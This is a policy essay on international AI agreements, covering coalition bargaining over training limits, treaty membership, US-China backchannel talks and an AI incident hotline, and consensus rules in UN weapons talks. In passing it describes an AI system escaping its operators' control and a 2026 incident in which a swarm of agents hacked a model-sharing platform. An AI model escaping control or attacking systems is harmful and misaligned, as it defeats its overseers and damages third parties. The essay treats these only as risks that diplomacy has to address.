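The basic model assumes identical states, which is a bad description of AI. Suppose instead that there are two leading developers. When either one holds back, it loses 10 and each of them gains 6. If both hold back, each has a net gain of 2, and if one leaves the agreement, the other stops holding back too. Two members are enough for a stable agreement because each contributes so much.

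Suppose a smaller state has a few large data centres. Its restraint would be worth 1 to each of the two leaders, but joining would leave it 1.5 worse off, so it will not join without compensation. If each leader transfers 0.8 to it, the smaller state gains 0.1 overall and each leader gains 0.2. If its restraint were worth only 0.5 to each leader, their combined gain of 1 would be too small to cover its loss. The leaders should recruit states whose restraint is valuable to them and requires little compensation. Access to advanced chips is an obvious form of compensation.

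Inequality between countries does not always help. Grabisch and colleagues cite work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large stable agreements appeared only when they included countries that contributed little, so emissions barely fell. An AI agreement could similarly reach a hundred signatures by adding states with no prospect of training a leading model. Those signatures may have diplomatic value, but organisers shouldn't count them as risk reduction.

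Grabisch and colleagues include a penalty for leaving in their own model and find that it can support a larger agreement. For AI, the penalty might be losing chip supplies or shared safety research.

### When every leading developer must join

Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would threaten everyone wherever it was built. If they are right, it would help little if four of five leading developers held back, because the fifth could still build one.

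Suppose that each of five states developing AI gives up 10 by restraining itself, and receives 15 in return if all five take part and nothing otherwise. Each state then comes out 5 ahead under a complete agreement and gets nothing if it leaves, so it has no incentive to free-ride. Some economists reach a similar result for climate agreements by assuming that any departure makes the whole agreement collapse. That threat is hard to believe where the remaining members would still benefit from cutting pollution. It is more believable for AI, because the remaining states would fear that the one that left was overtaking them.

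With more parties, however, each state must be confident that all the others will comply. In this example, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of full compliance is at least two-thirds. If a developer thinks that each of the others has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that they all comply is 90% with one partner and 73% with three. With four, it falls to just under 66%, which is too low. Better verification can make joining worthwhile again by raising those chances, and so can a clause that delays everyone's obligations until all the essential parties have joined.

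Every essential party also has a veto, whatever the voting rules. In the example, the other four developers stand to gain a total of 20, so the fifth could demand almost that much to sign. The consensus rule makes this problem worse by giving vetoes to non-essential states as well. Organisers who face an all-or-nothing risk therefore have good reason to keep the list of essential parties short, for instance by controlling chips early enough that a fifth developer never emerges.

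Much of the dispute about the right size for an AI agreement is over whether danger rises gradually with the number of reckless developers or whether one uncontrolled project is enough for catastrophe. In the first case, a partial agreement is useful and free riding is the main worry. In the second, an agreement that omits a capable developer mostly gains time. A government could reasonably hold the first view about cyberattacks and the second about superintelligence.

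### Are wider agreements shallower?

Adding more states to an agreement may weaken its terms, even if those states are willing to join. Political scientists call the strength of an agreement its depth and the number of members its breadth or width. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a paper on world trade rules, describes a real conflict between depth and breadth as one of the most serious challenges to theories of international cooperation, because a body might then have to choose between demanding a lot from a few states and very little from many.

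Suppose seven states want limits of different strengths. On a scale where higher numbers mean stronger limits, three keen states want 10, 9 and 8, and four reluctant ones want 6, 5, 4 and 3. If all seven decide by majority, they will probably settle on 6, the preference of the state in the middle. The three keen states alone would settle on 9.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) proposed achieving both breadth and depth by having the keenest states start alone and admit others in sequence. In the seven-state example, the founders could adopt a limit of 9 and require broad consent to change it. Later members would then have to accept the limit to join and could not easily weaken it. Downs and colleagues examined the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements, and argued that this sequence greatly reduces the conflict between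 breadth and depth.

This method is very hard to apply to limits on AI training, because it begins with the states that most want to cooperate, and the essential parties to such limits are the United States and China, whether or not they are keen. Canada, Norway and Kenya could adopt a very deep agreement without slowing any leading developer. An agreement on training limits therefore has to admit the most important states first, ahead of the most enthusiastic. The method fits a weapons ban better, because many states could usefully give up a weapon before the largest military powers agree.

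Gilligan (2004) objected that the conflict arises only when every member has to adopt the same policy, because the least willing state then lowers the common standard. If members can accept different levels of obligation, a reluctant state can join at a low level without affecting the obligations of more willing states. An AI agreement could vary its transparency requirements this way, with leading developers accepting inspections and other members only filing annual reports. Varying the training limit itself would be risky, because a state with a looser limit could overtake the others, and they would know that when they signed.

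Data on environmental treaties suggest that strong terms don't always deter states from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, tested whether deeper treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 global environmental treaties. They examined separate features of depth, including how specific the obligations were and whether the treaty provided for monitoring, dispute settlement or assistance. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement had no such effect, and treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members.

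This is only moderately encouraging for AI agreements that rely on inspection. Negotiators may include monitoring mainly where they already expect states to accept it, and checking a river for pollution is much less intrusive than examining a rival's most advanced data centres. The finding about specific obligations is probably more relevant, since a numerical limit on training is about as specific as an obligation can be.

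### What rational design theory predicts

In their theory of how states design institutions, Koremenos and colleagues distinguish between number and membership. Number means the states that can affect a problem or suffer from it, while membership means the states an institution chooses to admit. Their measure of number also accounts for inequality among states, since many may have an interest in a problem that only a few can do much about.

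They offer three conjectures about membership:

- **Enforcement:** the greater the temptation to cheat, the more restricted membership should be.
- **Uncertainty about preferences:** the less states know about one another's intentions, the more restricted membership should be. Demanding conditions for entry then help to screen out states that don't intend to cooperate.
- **Distribution:** the harder it is to divide gains and burdens, the more inclusive membership should be, because additional states create more possible trades.

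These considerations conflict for AI, and Koremenos and colleagues do not claim that they are always consistent. A training limit involves strong temptations to cheat and considerable doubt about intentions, both of which favour a small group. It would also produce a hard argument over who gives up what, which favours a large group. Extra members help with that argument only if they have something to offer the essential parties. Taiwan and the Netherlands, the home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, clearly do. A state with no chips, capital or leading developers makes few new trades possible.

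Screening has a similar limit because it only works on optional members. An institution can refuse such a member if it won't declare its data centres, but refusing the United States or China would make the agreement fail.

The theory may also overstate how much governments design institutions around problems. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club* argues that founding states tend to choose members by geopolitical alignment, and that vague entry criteria let them admit allies while delaying rivals or demanding more from them. Choosing members this way is a particular danger for AI security. Allies are the easiest states to recruit, but the G7 and Pax Silica both exclude China, one of the two states that a training limit must include.

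### Membership in proposed AI treaties

Researchers who have proposed AI agreements disagree about which states should join and where to set the limit on training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared earlier proposals and found training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. The lowest threshold would cover developers in many more countries than the highest, so these proposals also differ in how many states they would need. The table compares their own proposed treaty with several other proposals, including three ideas from Haydn Belfield that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises, and Plan A, a proposed pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses.

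| Proposal | Who takes part | Who controls or checks the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | A council of the two founders, which can expand; each member has a veto |
| Finke's scenario | NATO members and China | A new organisation, which sets conditions for relaxing the limit after a fixed period |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Inspectors, who count chips and audit data centres |
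| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | States that join | The parties, which meet at least once a year to review the threshold |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | States that join | A network of AI safety institutes, which could pause development |
| Belfield's institutions | Wide membership for a chip agreement modelled on the NPT; the United States and its allies for a joint project on leading models | An agency modelled on the IAEA |

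Belfield's plan treats chips and model development separately, which makes sense under the essential-party test. A chip agreement works better as more suppliers and buyers join, while a joint project to build advanced models needs only states that trust each other with them. But a project limited to American allies would not by itself restrain China, which might well see it as a reason to speed up its own AI development.

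Finke assumes that some capable states stay outside, to test whether the agreement would survive. He imagines that a state previously far behind acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so he recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. That is fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Leaving out capable states therefore has a drawback even for the members, because the more of them they leave out, the easier they have to make withdrawal.

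A two-state agreement has a time limit. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power would keep growing during the pause even if both sides complied, so a government that cheated later could reach that level faster than it could have at the start. This danger grows more quickly when the two countries have similar capabilities, so parity could shorten a deal's life even though it might make the deal seem fairer.

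### The case against a two-member council

Scher and colleagues' draft is the most detailed of these proposals, and it gives by far the most power to two governments. The United States and China would initially make up the whole Executive Council. They would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and pay for it, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could select other states to join its discussions. This arrangement is meant to let the agreement adapt quickly, since few governments would have to approve a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could alter some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

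The terms are harsh for other members. A university in Brazil would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site to carry out a training run above 10²² FLOP, an amount of computation that about $500,000 worth of chips can do in a week. Brazil would have no corresponding right to approve training in California or Beijing. If it refused to join, the members would deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them.

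Scher and colleagues compare their council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only loosely fits the comparison, since that board has 35 member states. They allow the council to grow, and they expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their interests. France, Britain or India could presumably bargain for a seat, but smaller states would have much less leverage.

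Excluded states object partly on principle, arguing that a catastrophe would affect them too, so they should have a say in preventing it. Falkner reports that developing countries objected strongly on these grounds to proposals for small climate clubs. One proposal tried to meet the objection by including the most vulnerable countries alongside the most capable and the most responsible. An AI equivalent might reserve seats for states that would suffer badly from AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered pandemics but have few means of defence.

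They also have a practical argument, which may be more persuasive in Washington and Beijing. States that resent an agreement have less reason to enforce it, and some will look for ways around it. The NPT has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this record and argue that even one superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, their agreement would need better compliance than the NPT has had, so resentment among states would be an even more serious problem for it.

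The United States and China could reduce that resentment and give up little if they kept their vetoes over the training limit but shared control of other decisions. For example, the draft allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which the two founders can also veto. A wider board could instead decide these exceptions within limits the founders had already accepted. Brazil would still need inspectors for a large training run, but they could come from a pool that included Brazilians, and its government would vote on which medical projects qualified.

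## Private talks between two governments

An AI agreement between the United States and China will probably begin in private talks between the two governments, even if other countries join later. Usually only the offers stay confidential, but a government can also hide a whole negotiating channel from its own diplomats, as Richard Nixon's White House did during the SALT arms talks with the Soviet Union.

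### What negotiators gain from privacy

In private talks, a negotiator can suggest a concession and later deny having offered it. Suppose a Chinese official wants to know whether the United States would ease a chip restriction if China gave notice of its large training runs. Asking in public would show the Americans, and opponents in Beijing, that China might give notice before anyone knew what it would get in return. In a private meeting, the official can ask the question as a hypothetical. If the Americans show no interest, China's official position has not changed.

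John F. Kennedy relied on private talks during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, but that the promise had to stay secret. When the Soviets tried to record it in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. The United States removed the missiles the following spring.

Such promises need secrecy because a leader has to bargain with the other government while also winning approval at home, whether from a legislature, a ruling party, ministries or companies. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, called this a two-level game. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

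Suppose limits on AI are scored from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete halt). Anything from 0 to 5 is politically acceptable in the United States, and anything from 4 to 8 in China, so a deal is possible between 4 and 5. If a newspaper then reports that the White House is considering 5, senators may make it promise to go no higher than 3. The overlap disappears, although neither country's underlying interests have changed. In private, the negotiators could have settled on 4 and worked out how to compensate the objectors before announcing anything.

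However, secrecy only postpones the problem of approval. If a leader signs an agreement that could not win domestic approval, the country may fail to comply even though the leader intended to. Putnam called this involuntary defection, and it is a serious risk when private companies have to carry out the agreement.

Privacy also makes it easier to back down. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) introduced the term "audience costs" for what leaders lose at home when they make a public threat and then retreat. Suppose a government would lose 4 points by accepting the other side's terms and 6 by ending the talks. It should accept. But if it has publicly vowed never to accept those terms, and would lose another 3 points by breaking the vow, accepting now means losing 7, so it will walk out.

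In Fearon's theory this is partly an advantage. A government that has made it harder for itself to back down is less likely to be bluffing, so its opponent has reason to take the threat seriously. But the opponent has voters or party rivals too. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a choice between public and private threats and found that a private threat can work well enough, because the other government can give way without public humiliation. His example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt privately warned the British that he would impose the American line if arbitration failed, and the British member of the tribunal sided with the Americans.

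Researchers dispute the size of audience costs. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) gave American adults a story about a foreign invasion. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) studied real crises and found that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to escape, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. For AI, the costs probably vary by subject, since few voters would notice a retreat on how to test a model, but many politicians would notice one on selling chips to China.

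Third, private talks let governments exchange sensitive facts. A government reporting that an AI system has escaped its operators' control might have to explain which weakness the system used. Publishing that explanation would help criminals and embarrass the company involved, and a government that expects publication may not report the incident.

### What privacy costs

Audience costs also give governments a reason to keep their promises, so a private promise is easier to break. Kennedy could have left the missiles in Turkey, and the Soviets would have had no document to prove that he had promised to remove them.

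Publicity can help a deal at home. Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Both policies already had supporters inside those governments, and the international bargain strengthened those supporters against their opponents. A secret agreement cannot do this because the supporters don't know about it.

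*Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (Stasavage 2004) models the tradeoff between public and private bargaining when constituents are unsure of their negotiators' loyalty. When constituents can watch, negotiators take tough positions to prove their loyalty, and talks break down more often. In private, negotiators stop posturing, but constituents can no longer tell a good bargain from a sell-out. The model fits American officials dealing with China rather well, since any concession exposes them to the charge of being soft on a rival.

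Central banking offers better evidence on this than diplomacy does. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee kept verbatim transcripts of its meetings without most members' knowledge. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed admitted that the transcripts existed and decided to publish them with a five-year delay. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to compare what members said about the chairman's proposals before and after the change. Members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew that outsiders would read their words.

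A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of openness from other changes at the Fed in those years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, addressed this by comparing newer members, who had reputations to build, with veterans. Openness made the newer members more conformist when they discussed policy, but it also led them to prepare better and bring more data, and their influence on the debate grew overall.

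The Fed committee's members were colleagues rather than rival negotiators, and fear of publicity made them conform, whereas Stasavage's negotiators posture. Still, both results give two governments a reason to keep their offers private and bring well-prepared experts into the room. The SALT talks show what can happen when governments keep their offers private without bringing in such experts.

### The Kissinger-Dobrynin channel

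The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, led the American delegation. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was already meeting Dobrynin privately in Washington.

By early 1971 the official talks had stalled. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on missile defences alone. The United States refused to limit its defences while the Soviet offensive missile force kept growing. Either government could have moved first, but only by publicly abandoning the position it had defended for a year.

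Between January and May 1971, Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise between the American demand for a full treaty on offensive weapons and the Soviet demand to deal with missile defences alone. The two countries would concentrate on a treaty limiting missile defences and would agree at the same time on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The two governments announced the compromise on 20 May, and a year later they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement freezing offensive missiles.

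Smith learned of the deal the day before the announcement. His delegation had been negotiating for months without knowing what the White House had offered, while Moscow could compare the American positions in the two channels.

The "certain measures" also left unclear whether the freeze covered submarine-launched missiles, which the Soviet Union was building quickly. Raymond Garthoff, a member of Smith's delegation, recounts in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) that Dobrynin had asked about this and that Kissinger indicated he could accept either answer. The answer mattered to the American military, but when the delegation tried to include submarine missiles, the Soviets replied that the leaders had never agreed to it.

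Kissinger had to reopen the subject himself, on a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972. The final agreement did cover the submarines, but its ceilings were high. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 missile launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. The Soviets had to retire older missiles to reach their ceiling. Even so, the unequal numbers angered Senator Henry Jackson and many of his colleagues, and Congress asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

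Smith's memoir *Doubletalk* (1980) blames the secrecy for such mistakes. Kissinger defended the private channel in *White House Years* (1979), arguing that official channels could not have broken the deadlock. Both accounts can be right, because the bargain of May 1971 required two people who could speak for their leaders and make concessions in private. Specialists were also needed to define the missiles, but letting one or two of them read the draft would have been enough.

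In the same months, technical groups from the official delegations prepared an agreement on nuclear accidents, which the two governments signed in September 1971. It obliges each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. This agreement is much closer to what the United States and China now want for AI than anything Kissinger and Dobrynin negotiated.

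### US-China talks from 2023 to 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. The meeting took six months to arrange and was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It lasted one day.

The American technical specialists and Chinese diplomats who met there also had different agendas. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American technology restrictions and argued for the UN as the main forum for AI governance. The two governments issued separate statements and announced neither joint decisions nor a date for another meeting.

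The one clear result of this period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either side, since neither has announced any wish to let a machine make that decision, and it contained no means of checking compliance. But both governments published it. Even this agreement was not assured, because China had suspended separate nuclear arms control talks only four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

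Biden left office two months later, and no second meeting followed. Twenty-eight months passed between Geneva and the next official dialogue on AI.

### The 2026 dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The first session took place in New York around 20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs economic policy, led the Chinese side, according to a CCTV report that Wallstreetcn republished (2026).

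The talks went ahead even though, twelve days earlier, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the charge groundless.

Trump lowered expectations during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit still turned Bessent's proposals into commitments from the leaders. Within six days of the New York meeting, both governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to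 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), did not quite match. The United States promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one "in November 2026". The American text called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text called it AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The disagreement over the name is fairly harmless, but it suggests that officials had not finished a common text in two languages, which would matter a great deal for a rule about when to send a warning.

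### Whether the November round took place

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record that the November round took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident line, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 10 November, he told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, including the planned exchange of testing methods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

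Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or an agreement on military AI. Five days later, Gilad Abiri (2026) discussed what the dialogue should take up next in an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The article's photo caption still described the round as scheduled for November.

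The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised. A delay would not be very unusual either. The meeting promised at Woodside took six months to happen. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi set up in May 2026 to manage tariff cuts, first met on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). But the governments had named a month for the AI round, and neither has publicly explained what happened to it.

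What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen is also uncertain, because almost all the details come from the American side. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That went further than his position in September, but on the same day he also promised not to allow strong regulation of AI.

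Bessent described a more definite agreement on military AI but gave two versions of it in one interview. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first version would cover a drone choosing its route. The Chinese account supports only a general commitment to human control. Until Beijing confirms one of Bessent's versions, other governments should treat the military agreement as an American description of a private conversation.

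A weakness of private commitments is that no published text can settle a dispute over what was promised. If China used an autonomous weapon next year, the United States could accuse it of breaking a promise, and China could reply that Xi never made that promise.

### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete product of the dialogue, and it does not require either government to limit its technology. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Sun said the two sides would not need to trust each other first, only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities.

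So far the governments have said little about the channel beyond its purpose. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

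Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both times the two sides had a way to talk, but officials in Beijing were unwilling to do so until the leadership had decided on a position, and a new line will not change that by itself.

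The two governments could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what a first message must contain. It might give the time of the incident, the type of system involved, whether the activity is continuing, and whether the sender's government authorised it. An official could send those facts without apologising or accepting blame. Sun recommends named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. It would also be useful to practise constantly, as the operators of the Moscow-Washington hotline do by exchanging test messages every hour.

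One hard case for testing the rules is whether the United States should have warned China in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the agents had also entered Chinese networks, Chinese officials might have mistaken an accident for an American attack. But OpenAI would probably have known before the US government did, and the channel has no announced role for companies. Requiring governments to warn each other within an hour would do little good if developers could wait a week before telling their own government.

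The channel also works only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This order is sensible because incident reports would give the two sides actual failures to discuss, and it is easier to agree on a test for a failure that both have seen.

### AI talks inside a trade channel

China's commerce ministry says follow-up work on the September consultations will stay within the trade mechanism, according to Global Times. At least for now, the AI dialogue therefore depends on Bessent and He and on whatever else they have to negotiate.

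The best argument for the arrangement is that it gives the talks access to both leaders. Bessent and He prepare the meetings between Trump and Xi, and when one of them made a proposal on 20 September, the leaders approved it by the 26th. The 2024 delegations had no such access. Bessent and He also meet regularly already, so the AI talks don't depend on a special invitation that either government could refuse to send.

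The trade channel also covers tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods on each side, farm purchases and supplies of rare earths, so a government that gave up something on AI could in principle receive something in one of these areas. The opportunity is limited, though, because the concession China most wants is access to chips. The Commerce Department administers American export controls, and Bessent has disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about them, although he played down the difference after Shenzhen. Lutnick's department would have to carry out any offer on chips. If it refused, Bessent could not deliver what he had offered, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

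Trading can also make the easiest items harder to agree on. Both countries benefit from a warning line, so neither should have to make a concession to get one. But once it is negotiated alongside soybeans, a negotiator may be tempted to demand a concession for it or threaten to withdraw it. China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan shows how readily a government will use a security dialogue to protest something else.

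The two governments will have plenty to protest about. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The tariff deal remains unfinished, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi may have to settle the truce's future when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs and the tariff deal to test the détente. So far, the September dialogue has survived the copying accusations and the leaders have met despite the new chip rules, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether those rules disrupted the November round.

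The lack of specialists is probably the more lasting problem. Finance and commerce officials can arrange a meeting on AI, but they cannot judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good or explain how a military uses autonomous systems. Neither government has published a list of technical or military participants in the AI dialogue. The memorandum on military crisis communications is separate from that dialogue, so an autonomous drone that strays across a border could fall under both or neither.

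Adding specialists is not always enough, because governments also keep secrets from their own officials. During the SALT talks, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his delegation. American trade officials may lack clearance for intelligence on AI-assisted cyberattacks, and their Chinese counterparts may know little about the armed forces' AI programmes. Whoever answers the incident channel, at any hour, needs clearance for such information or a colleague who has it.

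The two governments could keep the trade channel's advantages and fix much of this by dividing the work. Bessent and He would remain the political leads, approve the mandate and handle anything that requires a concession. A permanent technical group would run the incident channel and compare testing methods, joined by an officer from each military when the talks involved weapons. The same leaders have already accepted this kind of structure for agriculture, where the Board of Trade is setting up a working group.

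The incident channel should also have its own short text, in which both governments promise to keep it open whatever happens to tariffs or export controls. A government could still ignore that promise, but closing the channel would then be a public breach, with consequences that quietly postponing a meeting does not have.

### Signs that a private channel is failing

Participants can tell whether a private channel is productive, but outsiders cannot easily do so because they hear nothing either way. The participants should decide at the start what the channel has to deliver and by when, so that they do not judge its success by how friendly the talks are. They should also expect to publish the result once the bargaining is over, even if the offers stay confidential, because unpublished promises are the easiest to break.

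| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments describe the same agreement differently | Leaders agreed on a phrase without applying it to cases | Have bilingual specialists settle one short text, and publish it |
| An announced meeting date passes without explanation | The talks depend on summits or on a few busy people | Let a working group meet on fixed dates; announce a new date for any postponed round |
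| Delegates refer every technical question back to their capital | The delegation lacks specialists or clearance | Add technical and military staff, and give one of them the right to question drafts |
| A tariff or chip dispute stops talks on AI incidents | One mechanism handles both subjects | Give the incident channel its own staff and text |
| Official negotiators learn of their own government's offers from the other side | A backchannel has bypassed the delegation | Brief the chief delegate and keep one shared record of offers |
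| Leaders announce limits that agencies or companies do not carry out | The people who must approve or apply the deal had no part in it | Consult them before signing, and delay the start date until they can comply |
| Test messages on the incident channel go unanswered | No one on duty has authority to reply | Name a duty officer, and authorise a factual first reply without political approval |
| Several rounds pass with no new facts, drafts or tests | One side values the appearance of dialogue more than its results | Set one small task with a deadline; if it fails, suspend the round and keep the incident channel open |

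## Talks open to all states, and what to do when one blocks

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Turkey, Sudan or Pakistan. That hardly matters for a limit on training the most capable models, but it matters a great deal for weapons. Many armies will buy military AI or assemble it from commercial parts, and some already use AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). A forum open to every state can propose the same rule to all of these governments, including those that will use AI without building a leading model.

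### What wide forums add

A wide forum can also give a rule legitimacy, because the governments that have to follow it had a chance to write it. At UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Russia called the REAIM summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions, as Just Security reports. The organisers had left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, so the complaint was partly self-interested. But any government could make the same complaint about a rule it first saw in finished form.

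A widely accepted rule can also outlast the government that proposed it. The United States led a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, won considerable support for it among like-minded states, and has since suspended its efforts. Similarly, Barack Obama restricted US use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022. The parties to the landmine treaty also changed governments many times, but none left it until 2025.

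### The arithmetic of consensus

Wide forums have these advantages, but they often give every member a veto. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of accepting a text and decides independently. With n parties, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95ⁿ.

| Parties | Chance of consensus if each is 95% likely to accept | If each is 99% likely to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
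| 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 128 | 0.14% | 28% |

The 128 parties to the CCW would have an even chance of reaching consensus on a text only if each were about 99.5% likely to accept it. Under majority voting, a text that each party was only 60% likely to support would pass about 99% of the time.

The table assumes that states decide independently, so it usually understates the chance of consensus. EU members coordinate their positions, small states often follow an ally, and every delegation reacts to the same draft, all of which can lead states to accept or refuse together. If the 128 parties followed ten leaders, and only the leaders decided independently, the chance of consensus would be 60%. If all 128 accepted or refused together, it would be 95%.

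Other simplifications in the formula make consensus look easier than it is. Some states want opposite things, so a change that wins over one of them loses another. States also differ widely in how likely they are to accept. If 127 parties are certain to accept and the last has a 5% chance of doing so, consensus has a 5% chance. But the average party is more than 99% likely to accept, and putting that average into the formula would give 39%. Counting supporters is therefore a poor way to forecast a consensus negotiation, and a chair would do better to find the least willing state and ask what it could accept.

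The formula also treats the text as fixed, but chairs rewrite a text until the objections stop. So the 0.14% is better read as the chance that a demanding text is adopted unchanged. Long consensus negotiations quite often end in agreement, but on a much weaker text than most participants wanted.

### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Its expert group on autonomous weapons finished its report in September 2026. Xinhua, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that the last changes were made on the final day in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civic groups excluded. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly double the number of diplomats other delegations had, and revised the text faster than smaller delegations could follow.

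The United States and Russia removed requirements from a draft U.N. agreement that AI weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that a person review AI-selected targets before a strike. The Post based its report on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Several of the deleted clauses resembled rules in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise. American commanders had worked under similar rules for three years, so Washington probably did not think them impossible to follow.

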